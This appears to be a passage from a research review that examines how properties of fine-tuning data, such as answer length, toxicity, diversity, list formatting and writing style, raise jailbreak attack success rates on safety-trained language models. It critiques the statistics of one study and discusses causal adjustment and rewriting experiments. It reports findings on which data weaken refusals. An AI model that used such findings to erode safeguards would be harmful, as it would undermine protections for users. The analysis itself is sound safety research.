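With ρ = 0.714 and n = 18, t is 4.08 and the p-value is 0.0009, matching the reported value. With n = 6, t is 2.04 and the p-value is 0.11. The p-values for the other features also fit 18 observations. Six datasets times three attacks is 18, so the team probably entered each dataset once per attack. Their released code should show whether they did.

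This is pseudo-replication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were independent. Measuring six people's blood pressure with three cuffs gives 18 readings, but the sample is still six people. Here, the three results for each dataset come from the same fine-tuned model and the same requests, and all three are paired with the same answer length. Testing more attacks makes each model's ASR more reliable, but it doesn't add any datasets with long or short answers.

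For a sample this small, it is better to count the possible orderings than to use the formula. Of the 720 ways to order six datasets, 98 have a correlation of at least 0.714 with any given order, in either direction. A feature unrelated to ASR would therefore correlate this strongly 98/720 of the time, so the exact p-value is about 0.14. With six datasets, a correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the 13 does.

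Testing 13 features adds another problem. If the features were independent and none mattered, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/13 = 0.0038. With six datasets, only a perfect correlation could pass, since its p-value is 2/720, or 0.0028. But the printed p-values are all far too small, so applying the correction to them would have removed only prompt diversity from the six significant features.

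### Answer length, diversity and toxicity

The features are also hard to separate from one another. Answer length and answer diversity have correlations with ASR of 0.714 and −0.714, which suggests that they rank the datasets in opposite orders. Average answer length rises from 45.5 tokens for legal to 123 for LAT-Harmful and 374 for CB-Harmful, while diversity falls from 0.882 to 0.670 to 0.636. The order may not be fully reversed, because two datasets with the same ASRs, such as legal and cybersecurity, could swap places without changing either coefficient.

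The reversal comes partly from how the type-token ratio is calculated. A ten-word answer may repeat no words, but a three-hundred-word answer will repeat "the" and "of" many times, so the ratio falls as texts get longer even if the writing is just as varied. If the orders are exactly reversed, no analysis of these six rankings can separate the effect of length from that of repetitiveness. A team that wants to study both should measure diversity over passages of equal length.

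Toxicity may correlate with ASR here mainly because it shows which datasets are harmful, regardless of any effect toxic language itself has. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gives answers an average toxicity score of 0.016 in LAT-Harmful and 0.020 in CB-Harmful, compared with 0.0008 in the legal dataset. Even openly harmful answers score close to zero, presumably because instructions for a crime can be polite.

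A feature that ranked CB-Harmful highest, LAT-Harmful second and the four ordinary datasets at random would have an average correlation of 0.71 with ASR across the 18 results. Answer length and both toxicity measures rank the harmful datasets this way, while diversity ranks CB-Harmful lowest and LAT-Harmful second lowest. The correlations of these four features with ASR range from 0.70 to 0.714 in size, which is about what we would expect if length, diversity and toxicity were unrelated to ASR among the ordinary datasets.

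An irrelevant feature could easily show the same pattern. There are 15 ways to choose two datasets out of six, so such a feature has a 2/15 (13%) chance of ranking the two harmful datasets either highest or lowest. Among 13 irrelevant features, we would expect one or two to do this.

### Causal mediation analysis

To explain how the features might affect ASR, Pandey and colleagues propose that certain data make the model's internal representations drift during training, which makes the model easier to attack. Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through such an intermediate step, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't.

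Call the feature T, the drift M and the ASR Y. The direct effect of changing the feature from t′ to t is

E[Y | do(T = t, M = m)] − E[Y | do(T = t′, M = m)]

E means the average, and "do" means that somebody sets the value on purpose. The direct effect is therefore the change in ASR when we change the feature but hold the drift at m. The indirect effect is the part that occurs because the feature changes the drift, and the total effect is the sum of the two. In the simplest version, two regressions give the estimates:

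M = a₀ + a × T

Y = b₀ + c × T + b × M

The direct effect is c and the indirect effect is a × b. For example, if a one-unit increase in toxicity raises drift by 2 units (a = 2), and each unit of drift adds 3 points to ASR (b = 3), the indirect effect is 6 points.

These estimates are causal only if nothing unmeasured affects any two of the three variables. The feature also must not affect any common cause of drift and ASR, even a measured one. The simple version also assumes that drift has the same effect on ASR at every value of the feature. Randomly assigning the feature would prevent confounding in the first regression, but not between drift and ASR, because drift itself isn't randomly assigned.

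Nobody assigned the features in this study either, and openly harmful content is an obvious confounder. If it causes both drift and compliance, and harmful datasets happen to have long answers, then length will predict drift and drift will predict ASR. The calculation would show an indirect effect of length even if shortening the answers changed nothing. The drift measurements are consistent with this explanation. Summed over ten checkpoints, drift was 0.042 for CB-Harmful, 0.027 for LAT-Harmful, 0.011 for the benign dataset and about 0.001 for each of the others.

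The team's estimates, with p-values in brackets, were:

| Feature | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.06 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.047) |
| Prompt length | −0.60 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.71) | −0.72 (0.043) |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 (0.18) | −0.01 (0.98) | −0.60 (0.047) |
| Prompt diversity | 0.68 (0.12) | −0.03 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.047) |
| Answer toxicity | 0.10 (<0.0002) | 0.84 (0.588) | 0.94 (0.039) |
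| Answer diversity | −0.89 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.79) | −0.77 (0.045) |

The direct effect of 0.84 for answer toxicity has a p-value of 0.588, so an estimate this large would be unsurprising if the true direct effect were zero. Under the usual normal approximation, the standard error is about 1.5 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 4. Pandey and colleagues still take the estimate as a sign of a clearer link between harmful answers and attack success.

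The row also appears internally inconsistent. The p-values for the total and indirect effects imply much smaller errors, and the direct effect is the difference between those two effects, so its error shouldn't be that large. The direct and indirect estimates may have been swapped without their p-values. The indirect effect would then be 0.84 with a tiny p-value and the direct effect 0.10 with a p-value of 0.588, much like the row for prompt toxicity. This is a guess that the code could confirm or rule out.

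Other parts of the table also need explaining. Answer length is missing even though it tied for the strongest correlation, and prompt length is included despite a correlation of only −0.246. The p-values for the total effects all lie between 0.039 and 0.047, although the effects range from 0.60 to 0.94. Most of the features were chosen because they had already correlated with ASR in the same six datasets, so testing them there again provides little independent evidence.

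The outcome in this analysis seems to be the ASR of a different attack, which changes the numbers the model receives as input instead of adding words. The team ran it every 50 training steps. The attack worked on 62.5% of requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it worked on 57.5% to 71.3% for models trained on ordinary data and 65.0% to 73.8% for those trained on harmful data. Between the last two checkpoints of the legal model, the ASR fell from 66.3% to 57.5%. The outcome is noisy and barely separates even the harmful datasets from the others. If the analysis counted each checkpoint as an observation, it also repeated the earlier mistake, since a dataset's features don't change during training.

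### Removing a fifth of the examples

Pandey and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the data. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest or lowest values of a suspect feature, then retrained on what was left of the cybersecurity and CB-Harmful datasets. They report that the attack success rate consistently fell by 5.56% for cybersecurity. For CB-Harmful, the largest falls were 14.89% after filtering by prompt sentiment and 8.51% after filtering by answer length.

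These percentages appear to be relative changes in the PEZ results. The cybersecurity model originally complied with 18 of the 80 requests, so one fewer is a fall of 5.56%. The CB-Harmful model complied with 47, so seven fewer is a fall of 14.89% and four fewer is a fall of 8.51%. So the improvement for cybersecurity is a single request, far too small to distinguish from chance. The seven-request fall is more interesting, but a repeat run could easily differ by that much.

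The comparison also needs a version of the dataset with a random fifth of its examples removed, because training on fewer harmful answers may make a model less harmful regardless of their length or tone.

### Stopping each run at the same loss

Pandey and colleagues trained on each dataset until the loss reached the same threshold. The loss is the average of −log(p) over the answer tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it falls as the model learns to predict the answers. Stopping at an equal loss prevents training from ending while the model still predicts a dataset poorly, but it makes the amount of training depend on the data.

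Suppose training stops when the loss falls to 1.0, and the model starts at 1.2 on one dataset and 2.5 on another. The first run may stop after a few dozen steps, while the second may need hundreds. A safety-trained model is likely to start with a high loss on harmful answers because it gives their opening words a low probability. It may therefore train longer on harmful datasets, and the longer training could explain part of any larger rise in ASR.

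Reaching the same loss on two datasets doesn't mean a model has learned the same amount from each. A model can predict the next token of standard legal wording much more confidently than the next token of a story, however well it has learned to write both. Reaching a loss of 1.0 may take only a little adaptation on formulaic answers but require memorising individual examples in a varied dataset.

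Loss is probably a better guide to how far training has gone within a single dataset than across datasets. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. But this doesn't show that models trained to the same loss on different datasets have changed equally. The result is also specific to emergent misalignment.

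Training for a fixed number of steps is easier to interpret, but it doesn't equalise how far the weights move. In Pandey and colleagues' checkpoints after 500 steps, the overall size of the LoRA weights was 19.3 for LAT-Harmful and 19.8 for CB-Harmful, compared with 18.7 to 18.8 for the ordinary datasets. A sensible compromise is to save checkpoints throughout training and compare the datasets both at equal steps and at equal loss. If a feature correlates with ASR in only one of these comparisons, the amount of training may explain the correlation.

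### How many datasets a screen needs

Screening is still a reasonable place to start. Writing matched versions of a dataset for 13 features would take far more work than measuring those features in existing data, and a screen can suggest which few are worth that effort. It can also reveal effects that nobody thought to test. In Pandey and colleagues' results, for example, training on CB-Harmful raised GCG's success on requests about drugs and dangerous chemicals from one in twelve to five in twelve, while training on LAT-Harmful left it at one in twelve. The two datasets might differ in topic, which someone could check.

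To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the 5% level, the number of datasets needed is roughly

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 datasets, and detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85. With a Bonferroni correction for 13 features, detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 50. A study of ordinary fine-tuning should use only ordinary datasets, because a few openly harmful ones can produce a correlation by themselves.

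Noise between training runs raises the number of datasets needed. If it makes attack success rate (ASR) vary as much as the true differences between datasets do, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35, and the team will need about 60 datasets instead of 29. Averaging four seeds per dataset would reduce this to about 37 datasets but require 148 training runs instead of 60. Adding datasets is therefore better than adding seeds if compute is the main constraint. Extra seeds make more sense when suitable datasets are hard to find.

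The effects of two properties are harder to separate when the properties vary together across datasets. If answer length and toxicity have a correlation of 0.7, separating their effects takes about twice as many datasets as it would if they were uncorrelated. Statistical adjustment also requires some long, clean answers and some short, toxic ones. A team can create some of this variety by taking subsets of existing datasets, such as the shortest and longest answers within one topic.

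One study with a collection of about the right size, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), combines 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will cause a statistically significant increase in the failure. The forecaster does well above chance without access to the model, so the data evidently contain useful warning signs.

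There are 8,704 possible combinations of model, dataset and failure, but only 32 datasets, which come from three families. A study of answer length using these results therefore has a sample size of at most 32, and effectively fewer if datasets in the same family closely resemble each other. A forecaster could also do well without identifying what causes the failures, for example by recognising harmful content but missing the other properties that matter.

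Using several models tests whether a correlation holds beyond a single model, though it doesn't increase the number of datasets. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages, fine-tuned six small models on each version with three seeds, and tested every model on 440 harmful requests.

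Gemma-3-1B became much more compliant with harmful requests after training in every language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant after training in every language except Chinese. This drop may partly reflect a loss of quality, since Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests. A screen using only Gemma would have given nearly the opposite result from one using only Qwen.

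Teams should also check whether a correlation depends on one or two datasets. Domingues and colleagues did this for their ranking of models by susceptibility to emergent misalignment. Rankings from pairs of their thirteen datasets had an average correlation of 0.80, although the least consistent pair reached only 0.33. When they left out any single dataset, the overall ranking still correlated at 0.905 or higher with the original. Teams screening data properties could recompute their correlations without each dataset in turn, then without each family of similar datasets. Leaving out one dataset at a time wouldn't be enough for Pandey and colleagues' data, because the remaining harmful dataset would still dominate.

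A larger screen could also include better-motivated features, such as perplexity, which was not among Pandey and colleagues' 13. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning on task performance, not safety. It found that datasets with lower perplexity under the original model produced larger gains, and that perplexity predicted those gains better than length or similarity to the test questions did. The perplexity of each answer's opening would be worth measuring separately, given the evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens.

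## Statistical adjustment for confounders

If datasets with short answers also tend to be toxic, a correlation between answer length and attack success rate (ASR) may be due entirely to toxicity. Statistical adjustment is meant to remove the influence of toxicity after the fact, by comparing short and long answers that are about equally toxic. Economists and epidemiologists rely on it when they can't run an experiment.

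No published study seems to have used these methods to estimate how a property of fine-tuning data affects refusals. The methods come from causal inference, and most evidence on how well they work with text comes from sources such as product reviews and hospital notes. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many decisions in developing language models are causal questions, but expects that answering them will require new methods. An early precedent, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), adjusted for confounders to estimate how training data statistics affect a model's factual answers.

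*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses an outcome closer to refusals, attack success rate (ASR). It compares ASR with a trace that harmful fine-tuning leaves in a model's weights. The correlation between them was 0.55 to 0.94 across all sixteen combinations of model and attack. After controlling for the training objective and the stage of training, the correlation was 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.30 for OLMo and −0.18 for Mistral. So part of the overall relationship reflected how the models had been trained and for how long. But the trace is a property of the weights, and the study doesn't estimate the effect of any property of the data.

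### The adjustment formula

In a made-up example, a team fine-tunes the same model on 100 datasets and sorts them by length and toxicity:

| | Clean answers | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 10 datasets, ASR 12% | 40 datasets, ASR 34% |
| Long answers | 40 datasets, ASR 10% | 10 datasets, ASR 30% |

The average ASR is 29.6% for short answers and 14.0% for long ones, a difference of 15.6 points. But among clean datasets the difference is only 2 points, and among toxic ones it is 4. The adjustment formula averages these differences, weighting each by how common its group is:

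effect = Σ P(z) × (E[Y | T = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | T = 0, Z = z])

Here T is the property (1 for short answers), Y is the ASR, Z is the confounder, and the sum runs over its values z. Half the datasets are clean and half are toxic, so the effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. The other 12.6 points come from toxicity.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026), which studies artificial languages, explains why the raw difference in outcomes between datasets with and without a property is a misleading measure of the property's effect. Selecting datasets that have the property also changes which sources they probably came from, whereas setting the property deliberately does not.

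The within-group comparison above is called stratification. Regression adjustment fits ASR = a + b × short + c × toxic and uses b as the estimated effect of short answers. It also gives 3 points here, but only because the table is symmetrical. Regression generally gives more weight to groups in which short and long answers are evenly balanced. Matching compares each short dataset with a long one of similar toxicity and averages the differences. It gives 3.6 points because it estimates the effect of length in datasets like the short ones, most of which are toxic.

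Propensity weighting starts from the probability g(Z) that a dataset has short answers given its toxicity, which is 0.2 for clean datasets and 0.8 for toxic ones. The estimate is

effect = average of [T × Y / g(Z) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − g(Z))]

Each short clean dataset counts five times and each short toxic one counts 1.25 times, so the short datasets become half clean and half toxic. The long datasets are weighted the same way. The weighted averages are 23% and 20%, again a difference of 3 points. An augmented version uses the weights to correct the errors of a regression. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the regression or the propensity model is correct.

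A single adjusted number can still hide effects that differ between groups. *PoisonForge* (2026) studied what makes deliberate poisoning of training data succeed. The way the poison was inserted had almost no correlation with success before controlling for the other factors and a correlation of −0.19 afterwards. Its effect ran in opposite directions for different kinds of target, and these opposing effects had cancelled out. A team studying answer length should report the 2-point and 4-point effects as well as their average.

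All these estimates are causal only if the controls include every common cause of the property and the outcome, and the team measures the property and the controls correctly. There must also be overlap, which means g(Z) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every value of Z.

Data can sometimes refute the first assumption but can't confirm it. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, describe a check that uses one model to predict the property from the controls and another to predict the outcome from the controls and the property, then tests whether the two models' errors are related. Under their assumptions about noise, a relationship means the controls have missed some confounding, but finding none doesn't show that the controls are complete.

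### Double machine learning

A table is enough for one yes-or-no confounder, but topic and writing quality don't divide so neatly. Double machine learning lets flexible prediction models handle such controls. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain the general method. Applied to fine-tuning, it would work like this:

1. Split the training runs into, say, five parts.
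2. For each part, use the other four to train one model that predicts ASR from the controls and another that predicts the property from the controls.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, leaving a residual ASR, Ỹ, and a residual property, T̃.
4. Estimate the effect as Σ(T̃ × Ỹ) / Σ(T̃²).

A dataset is evidence that short answers do harm if its answers are shorter, and its attack success rate (ASR) higher, than predicted from its topic and toxicity. Fitting the prediction models on separate runs from the ones they help analyse keeps them from fitting the noise in those runs. Small errors in either prediction have little effect on the estimate because it uses the residuals of both answer length and ASR.

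The choice of prediction model still matters. Ahrens and colleagues revisit a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online marketplace, controlling for the text of the job. They found that reasonable choices of prediction model gave estimates different enough to change the conclusion. They also stress that the method can't replace careful thought about the assumptions.

Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) show in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* how this can happen even when the text contains all the necessary information. They took 50,000 film reviews and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive. They then controlled for an embedding of each review, which consisted of 768 numbers. Double machine learning was unbiased with ordinary linear models but stayed biased with lasso, which assumes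 that only a few of the numbers matter, and with random forests, which split on one number at a time. A rotation can mix all the numbers in an embedding without losing information, so there is little reason to expect a few of them to capture whether a review is positive.

A study of refusals would have few observations, because attack success rate (ASR) is measured for a whole trained model and each fine-tuning run therefore adds only one row of data. Even the 32 datasets in *Alignment Forecasting* could support a regression on perhaps two or three properties, but not flexible models with hundreds of controls. A team that could do hundreds of new runs could usually vary the property on purpose instead of adjusting for confounders.

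### When properties come together

If length and toxicity have a correlation of 0.9 across datasets, collinearity multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), or 5.3, and its standard error by 2.3. A standard error of 2 points would become 4.6, so a 5-point effect that would have been reasonably clear could easily be chance. With 32 such datasets, the two effects can be separated about as precisely as with six datasets in which length and toxicity are uncorrelated.

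With more than two properties, the factor becomes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one property's variance that the others together predict. If four properties all correlate at 0.9 with one another, the variance of each estimated effect rises 7.6-fold.

Dropping toxicity from the regression shrinks the standard error for length, but it can bias the estimate of length's effect. If length had no effect and one standard deviation of toxicity added 10 points to ASR, a regression without toxicity would attribute 9 of those points to length. The data can provide a good estimate of the effect of changing length and toxicity together. That may be enough to decide whether to use a particular source, but it doesn't show how to rewrite the source's answers.

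As the web forum and paid writers example showed, more data won't separate the effects of two properties that always occur together. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) proves this for image generation, and the argument applies equally to text. We can code each answer with four digits, one each for properties such as being short, toxic, list-like and informal, where 1 means the answer has the property and 0 means it doesn't. If a dataset contains only 0000 and 1111, we can measure the difference between those two combinations but not how much each property contributes to it.

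Demirel and colleagues also work out the smallest set of combinations that isolates every property. For four yes-or-no properties, the set has five combinations, such as 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Five are needed even if the effects simply add up, because there are still five unknowns: a baseline and four effects. This set gives the effect of each property when the other three are absent. It doesn't show whether toxicity does more harm in a list, and testing every such interaction would require all 16 combinations.

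The same properties are also entangled in ordinary instruction data, though less completely. *DataShield* found that the Dolly examples it scored as most risky had longer answers than the least risky ones and came more often from open-ended question answering. The least risky were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage, which tend to have short answers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that more than half of the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked most harmful were point-by-point lists, and their answers were also longer than average. Length, layout and type of task could each explain these patterns.

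Even designed experiments can be confounded. Wang and colleagues compared training on 1,000 different ordinary answers with training on two sets of refusals, which contained only 1 and 154 different texts. They acknowledge that this confounds the variety of the texts with what the texts teach the model to do. No statistical adjustment can separate the two here, and the team suggests generating more varied refusals.

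### Embeddings that contain the property

Text embeddings are a natural control for topic, but an embedding of an answer also captures its tone, layout and often its length. If toxicity is the property under study, the embedding may be enough to identify exactly which answers are toxic. The propensities then approach 0 or 1, which leaves no overlap between toxic and clean answers, even if they cover the same topics.

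Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, put a limit on how much overlap can remain:

share of texts with propensities between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the property from the embedding. If a classifier can recognise toxic answers with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

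Neubrander and colleagues tested ways to avoid this problem in 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. They generated documents from a mixture of topics, two of which contained the words that defined the property. Extreme propensities are those below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Controls | Bias, propensity weighting | Bias, regression | Extreme propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | – |
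| Full text | 0.090 | 0.019 | 99.98% |
| Text without the defining words | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| Full text, all linear signal of the property erased | 0.110 | 0.110 | about 0% |

Erasing everything that predicts the property restores overlap but makes the adjustment useless, because it also erases the confounders, which by definition help predict the property. Deleting only the words that define the property avoids this problem.

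The method worked less well on real language. In simulations based on Amazon reviews, Neubrander and colleagues masked the positive and negative words while training the model that produced the embeddings. With strong confounding and a yes-or-no outcome, this gave 97.7% of texts usable propensities, compared with 2.2% under an existing method. But adjustment reduced the bias only from 0.235 to 0.100. With weaker confounding, it reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029. Good overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that adjustment removes all of the confounding.

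They also applied it to register, testing whether companies respond on time less often to complaints with hedged wording than to confidently worded ones. The raw difference was −3.3 percentage points. After masking and adjustment it was −0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 2.3.

For fine-tuning data, a team could mask insults or remove bullet points before computing embeddings, but it couldn't remove the effect of length by deleting particular words. A simpler option may be to embed only the user's request, which gives the topic without containing the answer. *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (Li, Culotta and Mattei, 2025) made a similar separation, using some of a school's reviews to decide whether it had a bullying problem and the others as controls. Schools with reviews that mentioned bullying had average ratings 0.26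 standard deviations lower before adjustment and 0.16 lower after it.

In simulations with known effects, Li and colleagues found that adjustment helped when confounding was strong but did worse than the unadjusted difference when there was none. A setting that had worked better in simulations with weak confounding moved their real estimates back towards the unadjusted ones, so the fall from 0.26 to 0.16 depends partly on a tuning choice.

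Overlap can be poor even when the property is not part of the text. Zhang and Cai simulated treatments and outcomes for hospital patients and used doctors' notes as the control. Two existing methods gave 29% and 31% of patients propensities below 0.03 or above 0.97, because words irrelevant to the treatment made patients look more different than they were. Zhang and Cai's method keeps only the words needed for adjustment, which reduced the share to 11%. With propensity weighting, its average error was 0.70, compared with 1.19 and 1.39 for the existing methods.

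Confidence intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so in only 85% to 90% of simulations with the augmented estimator and 10% to 21% with regression alone. A narrow interval from a single method is therefore weak evidence that the adjustment worked.

### Controls that do harm

Adding controls can make an estimate worse when the controls are partly results of the data. Training loss and representation drift have this problem, even though they differ between datasets and may predict ASR. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* found that fine-tuning Llama models on the 1,000 examples it ranked as most harmful markedly shifted their representations of harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it ranked as least harmful changed them little.

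If toxic answers weaken refusals by causing drift, then comparing datasets with equal drift removes the effect the team wants to measure. Mediation analysis uses such comparisons to isolate the direct effect, but someone deciding whether to filter out toxic answers needs the total effect, which includes the effect through drift.

Controlling for drift can also make a property appear to affect ASR when it doesn't. Suppose toxicity has no effect on ASR, but an unusual format raises it from 10% to 30%. If the two occur independently, comparing all toxic datasets with all clean ones would correctly show no effect of toxicity on average. Now suppose toxicity and unusual format each add one unit of drift. Among datasets with exactly one unit of drift, the toxic ones have an ordinary format and an ASR of 10%, while the clean ones have an unusual format and an ASR of 30%, so toxicity appears to lower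 ASR by 20 points.

*Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) describes a related problem with images. A learned representation that encodes the property under study is partly caused by that property, so controlling for the representation can go wrong in the same way.

The safest control variables are those fixed before both the property being studied and training, such as the language, source and topic of the requests. Measuring a variable before training doesn't by itself make it a safe control. Perplexity, for example, can be computed with the original model, but it depends on how the answers are worded. If a warm register weakens refusals because the original model assigns it low probability, adjusting for perplexity hides that effect. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which studies how well safety training survives later fine-tuning, treats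 perplexity as a proxy rather than a cause. The overall correlation was only 0.28, and the study lists diversity, length and content safety as other factors.

### Errors in the toxicity scores

Adjustment can remove only the confounding that the controls capture, and toxicity scores come from imperfect classifiers. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) points out that using a classifier's predictions in place of the true confounder leaves some confounding.

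In a simple case we can calculate how much. Suppose length has no effect, one standard deviation of true toxicity adds c points to ASR, and the correlation between length and toxicity is r. Let λ be the reliability of the toxicity score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true toxicity while the rest is random noise. After adjusting for the score, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of length is

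false effect = c × r × (1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

With c = 10, r = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, adjustment reduces the false effect from 9 points to 5.1, so a fairly good classifier removes less than half of the confounding. If the correlation r is 0.5 instead, the same classifier reduces the false effect from 5 points to 1.25. In both cases, more training runs would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reduce the false effect.

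In tests on synthetic text with known effects, *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) found that more accurate classifiers didn't reliably give smaller errors in the causal estimate. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, lists errors in measured confounders as an open problem. Of the studies that *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed, 85% reported measures of classifier performance such as precision, but only one reported correcting for classification errors.

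*Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) explains that we can correct for a classifier's errors if we know how often it makes each kind of error. Suppose people label a sample of answers and find that the classifier flags 80% of toxic answers and 5% of clean ones. If a share p of the answers in a dataset is toxic, the classifier should flag a share of 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p). If it flags 35%, then p is 40%.

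Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the random error from a dataset's score, but not errors that affect the whole dataset. In a collection of politely worded abuse, the same classifier might catch only 20% of the toxic answers. If 40% of the answers were toxic, it would flag 11%, and the correction above would give an estimate of 8%. The team therefore needs hand-labelled answers from each dataset, or at least each kind of dataset, because error rates from one may not apply to another.

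## Rewriting the form of the data: length, layout and register

If a dataset has no long toxic answers or short clean ones, a team can write some. The usual design, an intervention on form, keeps the questions and the substance of the answers but changes how the answers are written. Every question appears in both versions, so topic and source can't differ between them, and the team doesn't have to measure or adjust for either. It is difficult to change one thing at a time, because almost any rewrite of an answer changes several.

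### Lists and mathematics

He and colleagues noticed that the harmless examples their methods had picked as most damaging were often lists or maths questions. To test these formats, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 Alpaca examples, with five runs for each kind:

| Training examples | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| The same random selections, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
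| Picked for being lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Picked for being mathematics | 56.3% | 10.0 |

Only the rewriting is an intervention, because the team found the list and maths examples by searching the instructions for phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate". Examples found this way differ from random ones in topic and length as well as format. In one Alpaca example from the paper, the task is to add 2 and 6, and the whole answer is "8." The 56.3% for mathematics could therefore come from the subject, the very short answers or the digits they begin with. Length is probably not the full explanation, since fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions, still gave an ASR of 41.0%.

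Rewriting the answers as lists, without changing the questions, raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 42.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly 32 to 53). The rise is too large to attribute to chance.

Oddly, the rewritten lists did more damage than the natural ones. One possible reason is that a model is already likely to begin with "1." when asked for a list but is less likely to do so when asked an ordinary question, so training on the rewritten lists has to change the model more. Another is that a keyword search also finds answers that aren't laid out as lists, such as Alpaca's answer to "List 3 planets in our solar system", which is "Mercury, Venus, and Earth." Measuring the probability the original model assigns to the opening of each answer would help to decide between these explanations.

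### Layout or first token?

Turning an answer into a list changes its first token as well as its layout. He et al. give adding "1." to the beginning of an answer as an example of their reformatting, so some answers may have changed little beyond that. They also suggest that training on lists may lead a model to start a reply with "1. The first step is..." instead of an apology.

Separating the two explanations takes four versions of each answer:

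| | Original opening | Opens with "1." |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The original answer | The original answer with "1." in front |
| List | The original first sentence, then a list | A list from the start |

If the first token causes the regression, both versions in the right-hand column will raise ASR, and if the layout causes it, both versions in the bottom row will. Another version that opens with a different unexpected word, such as "Answer:", would test whether any unfamiliar opening has the same effect. A short script can make most of these edits without the side effects of having a language model do them.

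Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They changed 10,000 Alpaca instructions to ask for a particular style, had GPT-4o write the answers, and fine-tuned three models on each style. Then they tested the models on 2,134 harmful requests that asked for the same style. The table gives the change in attack success rate (ASR) in percentage points. The last column gives the change when they also applied the penalty that Qi and colleagues designed to keep a model's opening tokens close to the original model's.

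| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +7.5 | +28.0 | +0.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +28.2 | +39.4 | +0.6 |
| News story | +39.7 | +1.6 | +34.2 | −1.0 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +43.7 | +56.7 | −6.5 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +16.0 | +13.2 | +0.2 |
| Code | +11.4 | +2.9 | +36.0 | +0.2 |

In Llama, a penalty protecting the opening tokens removed almost the entire rise in ASR for every style. Reduced learning may partly explain this for lists, where the gain in the model's win rate against GPT-4o's answers fell from 8.6 to 2.9 points. That explanation fits poems less well, because the gain fell only from 16.8 to 12.2 points and the rise in ASR still disappeared. The one clear exception was Gemma trained on Shakespearean English, where the penalty increased the regression from 16.0 to 26.7 points.

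So list data seem to weaken refusals mainly by changing how replies begin. The "1." in the data may not be responsible, because training on the bullet points further down an answer changes the same weights and could in principle change the openings too. The penalty would block that change as well, so we would still need the four versions to find out which part of a list matters.

### Test requests in the same style

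The effect of a format also depends on how the harmful requests are worded. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 Alpaca instructions unrelated to lists or poems and reduced each to its core request. They then wrote versions asking for a list or a poem, with the style phrase at the beginning or the end. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version three times and tested it on harmful requests in all the same styles.

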